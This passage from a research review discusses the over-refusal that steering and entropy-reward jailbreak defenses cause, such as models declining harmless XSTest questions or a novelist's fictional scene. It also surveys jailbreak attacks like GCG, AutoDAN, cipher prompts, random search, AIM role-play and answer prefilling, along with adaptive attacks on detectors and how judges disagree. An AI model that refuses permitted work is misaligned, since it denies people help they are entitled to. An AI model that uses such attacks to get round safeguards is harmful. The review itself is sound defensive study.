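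The team supports its claim by showing that a few entries of d are much larger than the rest. But even if the entries followed a normal distribution, the largest 5% would supply about 28% of the shift, and a larger α could make up the difference. The team also found that the largest entries nearly always work better than the same number chosen at random. This is expected unless α is raised to compensate, because a random 5% moves the state on average only about 5% as far along d as using every entry would. A fairer test would compare masks that move the state equally far along d. The claim would be much stronger if the sparse mask still preserved more helpfulness.

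### Tests by rival teams

Two groups have used Jailbreak Antidote as a baseline for defenses of their own. They tested the same three models against seven attacks, six of them shared. Defense success rates and win rates are in percent:

| Model | Test | No defense | Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdaSteer | 38.1 | 76.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 48.0 | 76.9 | 47.3 |
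| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaSteer | 41.4 | 69.6 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 20.6 | 47.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdaSteer | 30.3 | 41.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 24.7 | 43.9 | 36.8 |

The defense helped in all six comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, both groups came close to the original 78.0%. On Gemma-2-9B, both groups reached little more than half of the original 78.1%, and every win rate was below 50%.

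This is partly because the rivals included requests written in cipher or hidden in tasks such as completing code, which the Beijing team had not tried. In the AdaSteer test, Gemma-2-9B resisted none of the cipher attacks with or without the defense. The judges also differed. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the answer explicitly rejected the request, so a polite but useless reply counted as a failure of the defense, while the original judge would have counted it as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that these differences in definition make results hard to compare across papers.

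The rival researchers also had a reason to prefer their own methods, and the two groups share three authors. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues tried several settings of Jailbreak Antidote but report doing so only for Llama-3.1-8B. Some detailed results also conflict. On Gemma-2-9B under GCG, adding Jailbreak Antidote raised defense success from 90% to 98% in one test and lowered it from 75% to 1% in the other. Something probably went wrong in the second test, so the averages for Gemma deserve less weight than those for Llama.

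The Beijing team estimated over-refusal by counting how many answers to ordinary requests began with phrases such as "I cannot". This misses refusals worded differently, and ordinary requests rarely prompt refusals. Sheng and colleagues instead used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Jailbreak Antidote reduced the share of these questions that the model fully answered from 92.4% to 84.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.0% to 70.8% on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2.5-7B, it also reduced accuracy on grade-school math problems from 96% to 78%. Losses were smaller in the AdaSteer test, averaging about three points across XSTest and a similar set.

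A defense can block attacks easily if it also refuses harmless prompts. When Sheng and colleagues added an ordinary refusal direction to every prompt, Llama-3.1-8B resisted every attack but answered only 4% of the XSTest questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests, reports a similar result for JBShield, a related defense that works on internal states. With JBShield, no harmful prompt succeeded, but the model refused 87.6% of harmless ones, compared with 8.0% without a defense.

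Simple steering shows a similar trade-off in newer models. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) added a refusal direction to Qwen3.5-4B. This helped against single-message attacks, even when they put long stretches of unrelated text before the attack. The added text made safety instructions in the system prompt useless. Steering helped much less against attacks that escalate over several messages. Refusal steering and their main defense both raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, somewhat more than safety instructions did.

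Lowet and Kurzeja also report that vectors trained on successful and failed jailbreaks worked poorly on new kinds of attack. They list Jailbreak Antidote among the work they followed, but it computes its direction without any jailbreaks, so this criticism doesn't quite apply to it.

### Choosing when to steer

Jailbreak Antidote applies the same steering to every prompt. Its main successors dropped the 5% mask and instead steered some prompts more than others.

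Weixiang Zhao and colleagues argue that no fixed α can suit all attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN prompts lie almost three times as far from the refusal side as GCG prompts, and AdaSteer pushes them by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.08 for GCG prompts. Harmless prompts can lie on the same side as jailbreaks, so a push based on distance alone would make the model refuse them too. AdaSteer therefore also measures each prompt along a harmfulness direction and uses the result to push harmless prompts back toward an answer. It reached defense success rates of 86 to 92% on the three models, with win rates of 48 to 50%.

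AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, so that the new state is h + λΔh, where λ is the strength. The researchers calculate Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. Its defense success rate was 92 to 98%, again with win rates around 48. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a separate gate sets the strength for each token. This gave better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models.

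In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend the model without a preset direction. Their program tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while it writes, compared with when it read the prompt. If the spread stays unusually wide, the program shrinks or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the hidden states. Average defense success on Llama-3.1-8B was 97.0%, with 1.4% over-refusal. The paper's figures for Jailbreak Antidote match those in AdaSteer, except that two columns are switched, so they are not a third independent test.

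Steering only the prompts that a detector flags spares harmless ones, but attackers can target the detector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes such a defense. When attacks targeted its detector, their success rate rose from 3.7% to 15.3%. Jailbreak Antidote is less selective, but it has no detector to evade. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. By contrast, *CounterSteer* (2026), which steers AI agents away from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, argues that steering defenses must be tested against adaptive attackers. An attacker that kept rewriting its instructions gained 2.8 percentage points against CounterSteer and about 7 against each of its two strongest rivals.

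All these methods need access to the model's internals, so a company can use them on its own model, but a customer who can only send it prompts cannot. The Beijing team acknowledges that reversing its adjustment weakens safety. Steering can also weaken safety by accident. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering Gemma-7B toward answers in JSON, a common data format, lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 85% to 70%.

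Zhao's group has since tried a different approach. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), including Guobin Shen and Zhao, object that methods such as Jailbreak Antidote need separate calculations for every model and transfer poorly between models. Poor transfer is the more serious complaint, because the calculations take only minutes.

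Their method trains one small safety model and uses it to guide larger models of the same family. At each step, the program measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ and feeds the result into a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the same basic unit as in the group's spiking networks. Brief differences leak away, but if the difference is strong or lasts long enough, the neuron fires and the small model's prediction influences the next token. The large model rates the prompt's risk beforehand, and this rating determines whether that influence is strong or weak.

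## Measuring jailbreaks and training models to resist them, 2025 and 2026

Teams measured very different scores for Jailbreak Antidote on the same models, partly because they used different attacks and judges. In May 2025, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) released PandaGuard, software meant to standardize such tests, and used it to run a large benchmark called PandaBench. Guobin Shen and Dongcheng Zhao were co-first authors. The benchmark ranks models and defenses, but its most important result is that judges often disagree about the same answer.

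Later that year, Shen, Zhao and others proposed a training method called Safety Instincts, which uses a model's own confidence to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The method blocked nearly all the attacks in their main test. Its main weakness is that a model can be confident even when it is wrong.

### PandaGuard and PandaBench

PandaGuard divides a jailbreak test into four interchangeable parts. An attacker A rewrites a harmful prompt P, a defense D protects the target model M, and a judge J decides whether the attack succeeded. A single test is

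J(D(M, A(P)))

and the attack success rate is the average result over many prompts. Researchers can hold three parts fixed and swap the fourth by editing a configuration file. The software includes 12 defenses and 19 attacks, one of them from the group's own 2024 paper on jailbreaking.

For PandaBench, the team tested 49 models with all 19 attacks and 9 of the defenses, using the 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. Running every combination, with and without defenses, would produce about 930,000 answers. The whole project used about 3 billion tokens. As in the Jailbreak Antidote tests, an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer 10 out of 10.

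Without defenses, fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded against Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o, compared with more than 20% against DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B. Newer models were not reliably safer. Some Qwen3 models did worse than their Qwen2.5 predecessors, and the spread between models grew over time. Shen and colleagues conclude that safety comes from deliberate work by the developer rather than simply from model size or general progress.

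An average over 19 attacks can hide a serious weakness. A model that blocked 18 attacks completely but failed 57% of the time against the last would have an average failure rate of only 3%, yet a real attacker would use the attack that works. The strongest attack in PandaBench, a random search for effective wording, succeeded 24% of the time on average. AIM, an old role-playing prompt from the web, came next at 15%.

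The figures for closed models probably also understate the risk. The team used Llama-3.1-8B to generate the prompts for all the attacks that normally adapt to their target, then sent those prompts to every model. This made the comparison cheaper and more uniform, but a prompt tuned to one model often fails on another.

Defenses typically cut attack success by a third to a half, and weaker models benefited most. Requests involving malware, fraud and privacy stayed harder to block than others. The team suggests this is because harmful and legitimate answers on these subjects are similar, as when someone asks how a security flaw works.

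No defense did best on every measure. Methods in the SmoothLLM family used up to five times as many tokens, and some defenses lowered answer quality by up to 25%. A filter that rejects improbable text, such as the strings GCG adds, preserved quality but gave weaker protection. Paraphrasing the prompt was a reasonable compromise. The defenses that needed a helper model used Llama-3.1-8B, so a stronger helper might reduce answer quality less.

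The paper lists Jailbreak Antidote among the 12 defenses in the software, but its text doesn't name the nine that were tested or give a score for Jailbreak Antidote. The team probably left it out, because it needs access to a model's hidden states and many of the 49 models were available only through their developers' services. PandaBench therefore doesn't help settle the conflicting results from the rival teams.

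### How much depends on the judge

The team gave the same answers to a rule-based judge and three language models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The rule-based judge counts an attack as failed if the answer begins with a phrase on a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "Sorry", and as successful otherwise.

This rule wrongly counts a rambling answer with no harmful content as a successful attack. If an answer begins "As an experienced locksmith" and goes on to give burglary instructions, the rule counts it as a refusal, because "As an" is on the list, as is "Hello!".

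The model judges evaluate the content instead and classified far fewer attacks as successful. Their verdicts differed even though their instructions were identical, and GPT-4o was the strictest. All the judges agreed more about sexual content and harassment than about malware and economic harm.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

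Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each judged at random but gave each verdict as often as it usually does. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was only 0.071 to 0.126 between the rule-based judge and the model judges.

Suppose one judge flags 30 of 100 answers as jailbreaks and another flags 5, with 3 flagged by both. They agree on 71 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is 0.03/0.32, or about 0.09. Even if the first judge had flagged all 5 of the second judge's answers, kappa would be only 0.22. Part of the low agreement therefore comes from the rule-based judge flagging so many more answers.

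A defense's score from a single judge depends heavily on what that judge counts as a jailbreak. Its rank among other defenses is more reliable, but only if the judge applies the same standard to all of them. A judge can fail to do this when a defense changes the form of the answers. If steering makes a model ramble, for example, a rule-based judge counts the answer as a successful attack, while a model judge counts it as a successful defense. Jailbreak Antidote's original scores came from one model judge, so they don't show how often the defended model clearly refused.

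Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard*, the public site for the benchmark, charts the results for each of the four judges separately. This is better than a single combined score, but it cannot show which judge is right. Shen and colleagues plan to add human evaluation.

### A larger set of jailbreaks in 2026

A team at Huawei ran a similar comparison on newer models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026). They tested 32 open models from 13 families against prompts that included 56 jailbreak techniques. They ranked GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B as the safest. The most vulnerable families were Seed-OSS, Mistral and the models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model.

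In both studies, newer models were not reliably safer than older ones. The newest Mistral model did far better than one from 2023, but three models from the second half of 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. One of the three was openPangu, made by the team's employer, Huawei, which suggests that the team didn't favor its employer.

In PandaBench, larger models of the same generation tended to be safer, but Li and colleagues' Huawei ranking showed no consistent relationship between size and safety, and larger models were often more vulnerable within a family. The studies cover different models and measure different things. PandaBench averages over attacks, while the Huawei ranking takes the worst result on each dataset from several ways of planting misleading reasoning in the conversation, then averages those worst results.

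That choice also affects how the commercial models compare. On one set of harmful requests, supplying the start of the model's answer raised attack success on Gemini 3 Pro from 1.5% to 75.8%. GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. An average over many weaker attacks would have made Gemini look much closer to the other two.

The Huawei team used one judge, a safety model from the Qwen family, and took the majority of nine verdicts on each answer. Repeated votes reduce random variation, but they don't correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

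### Safety Instincts: confidence as a reward

PandaGuard measures safety but doesn't improve it. Training a model to be safer normally requires an outside signal of which answers are good, such as human labels. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking that signal from the model itself. Dongcheng Zhao is the second of its six authors, and ICLR 2026 accepted the paper.

The signal is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is

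H = −Σ p log p

If only two tokens are possible and each has a probability of 50%, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, H is about 0.06. The team averages H over all the tokens in an answer, so a low value means the model gave nearly all the probability to one token at each step.

In 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models, safe refusals had lower entropy than harmful answers. Refusals averaged 0.48 and harmful answers 1.16 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.65 and 1.02 for Qwen2.5-7B. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' earlier training, which had them produce refusals over and over. In their account, a jailbreak moves a model away from those patterns and toward text it predicts with less certainty.

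The groups still overlap, with a standardized difference between them of 0.58 to 1.02, depending on the model. If both groups followed normal curves with equal spread, a random harmful answer would have higher entropy than a random refusal about two times in three for the model with the smallest difference and three times in four for the model with the largest. Entropy is therefore a useful signal on average but a poor way to classify any single answer.

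The training method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning or SIRL, works as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to a prompt.
2. The program computes each answer's average entropy and uses the negative of that number as its reward, r.
3. It compares the four rewards with each other. Each answer's advantage is (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

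Suppose two of the answers are refusals with entropies of 0.4 and 0.5, and two are harmful answers with entropies of 1.1 and 1.2. The mean reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The refusals get advantages of 1.13 and 0.85, and the harmful answers get −0.85 and −1.13. The model learns to refuse without any labels marking which answers are safe.

The team took the prompts, but not the labels, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The paper gives both 15,000 and 20,000 as the number of prompts, and both 30 and 50 as the number of training steps. The most likely explanation is that the team planned 50 steps on a pool of 20,000 prompts and stopped at 30, since 30 batches of 512 prompts make about 15,000.

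The team compared SIRL with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on safe answers written or approved by people. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate model to score answers. The average defense success rates against 20 attacks, in percent, were:

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | RLHF | SIRL |
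|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 88.3 | 98.2 | 87.8 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 86.1 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 87.9 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 86.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 99.9 |

These figures are not comparable with those for Jailbreak Antidote, because undefended Llama-3.1-8B blocked far more attacks here than in any of the Jailbreak Antidote tests.

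DPO came close to SIRL on safety, so SIRL's clearer advantage is in ordinary helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 51.9% after SIRL and 31.7% after DPO. SIRL also left mathematics, coding and reasoning scores about the same or slightly higher. SFT looks like a weak baseline, since it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on competition mathematics from 77.6% to 31.8%, a bigger drop than a carefully tuned version should cause.

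The choice of judge is less of a worry here than for Jailbreak Antidote. The team also scored the answers with other judges, including the rule-based one, and SIRL did best with each. The team reports correlations above 0.85 between the judges' ratings. This is compatible with the low kappas in PandaBench, because judges can rank defenses alike and still disagree about many individual answers. Models trained with SIRL also tend to give short, plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

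According to the abstract, the defense success rate was above 89% on everything from fixed prompts to adaptive attacks. But in the detailed results, the Qwen models blocked only 71 to 89% of attacks when the random search could adapt to the trained model. The Llama models blocked all of these attacks.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Entropy measures how predictable an answer is, so a stock phrase like "I cannot help with that" would have low entropy whether or not the request was dangerous. A detailed answer to a harmless question allows many more choices of wording. Shen and colleagues compare refusals with harmful answers, but comparing refusals with helpful answers to harmless questions would be more revealing. If those helpful answers also have higher entropy than refusals, the reward favors refusing everything.

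In the team's training curves, mathematical performance first improved and then declined as the model began occasionally refusing harmless questions. Training beyond 30 steps added little safety and increased the risk of over-refusal. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model raised Llama-3.1-8B's defense success to 99.7% but lowered its reasoning score by 5.6 points.

The team recommends stopping early and tuning the penalty, but reports no score on XSTest or a similar test, so the amount of over-refusal at step 30 is unknown. In one example from the paper, the trained model refuses to write a scene in which a fictional doctor recommends heroin to a depressed patient. That counts as a blocked attack, but a novelist might make the same request.

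The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are harmful, with entropies of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. Because SIRL only compares answers within the group, the most confident harmful answer gets an advantage of 1.26, higher than the best refusal in the earlier example, and the model would become more likely to repeat it. The reward can't correct this because the program never checks what an answer says.

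This should be rare in models that already refuse most harmful requests. All four models blocked at least 82% of attacks before the training. Reversing the reward also supports the link between confidence and safety in these models. Rewarding high entropy lowered Llama-3.1-8B's defense success from 84.3% to 72.1%, while random rewards made almost no difference. But if someone trained a model to comply confidently with harmful requests, SIRL would probably make it less safe. The team did not test such a model.

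The claim that SIRL needs no human labels also needs qualifying. People had already trained these models to refuse and had assembled a set of prompts on which refusal is often right. SIRL strengthens the results of that earlier work. It is therefore useful as a second stage of safety training that needs no new human labels, but it is a poor substitute for the first.

### Chinese values and "co-alignment"

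Zhao also co-wrote two papers on what values a model should have. For *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 257,609 short rules of behavior in line with China's "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes patriotism, civility and the rule of law. Zhao is one of four equal first authors. The team drew on Chinese news and web sources and on two English-language collections, from which a language model removed rules that didn't fit the framework. People reviewed 36,000 of the rules.

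The team holds that alignment depends on culture and works better with concrete rules than with abstract values. Wu and colleagues also say that their framework is not meant to cover all values in Chinese society or to be universal.

To test the rules, they wrote scenarios in which one option followed a C-VARC rule and another followed a contrasting rule from the English-language collections. Five Chinese annotators chose the C-VARC option 87.5 to 98.2% of the time. Seven language models also mostly preferred it on subjects such as drugs and suicide. In political scenarios, the three Chinese models chose the C-VARC option 80 to 86% of the time, while the four American models chose it 25 to 47% of the time. The team treats politics separately when it describes the corpus as culturally consistent, but the choice of values makes the most visible difference in politics.

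Training on questions based on the rules raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a Chinese test of moral judgment by about 3 points and Qwen3-8B's by 4.6. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.8 points higher with this training than with training on questions based only on the names of values, mostly because the latter lowered the model's original score.

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the more ambitious paper, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Dongcheng Zhao is ninth of its 16 authors. Zeng and colleagues want humans and AI to shape shared values together, with human values changing too. They argue that the usual plan, in which only the AI adapts to human values, cannot work because a superintelligence would have no reason to keep values that humans had simply imposed.

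Their plan combines outside oversight, in which humans make the final decision, with "intrinsic" alignment. For intrinsic alignment, they want AI to develop a sense of self, empathy and an understanding of other minds, so that it avoids harm because it understands what harm is. They think this must start while AI is still controllable.

The paper proposes a research program but reports no experiments of its own. It also doesn't resolve the conflict between human control and shared values. If humans always make the final decision, the values are not fully shared, but if they don't, it is hard to tell a healthy change in human values from people giving way to a more powerful system. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees harmony.

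Safety Instincts fits poorly with the plan for intrinsic alignment, even though its signal comes from inside the model. Zeng and colleagues call alignment through human feedback "very misleading" and say that it cannot produce real moral AI, but SIRL depends on behavior learned through that training. A low-entropy refusal also involves no empathy or understanding of harm.

The co-alignment position is best credited to Zeng, who lists it as a personal research interest on the BrainCog site. Zhao signed the paper but has no known public talks or interviews in Chinese or English that would show how much of the position Zhao shares. Zhao currently describes spiking neural networks as the main research focus. Dongcheng Zhao is not an author of *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the group's broader benchmark of AI risks; the Zhao in that citation is Feifei Zhao.
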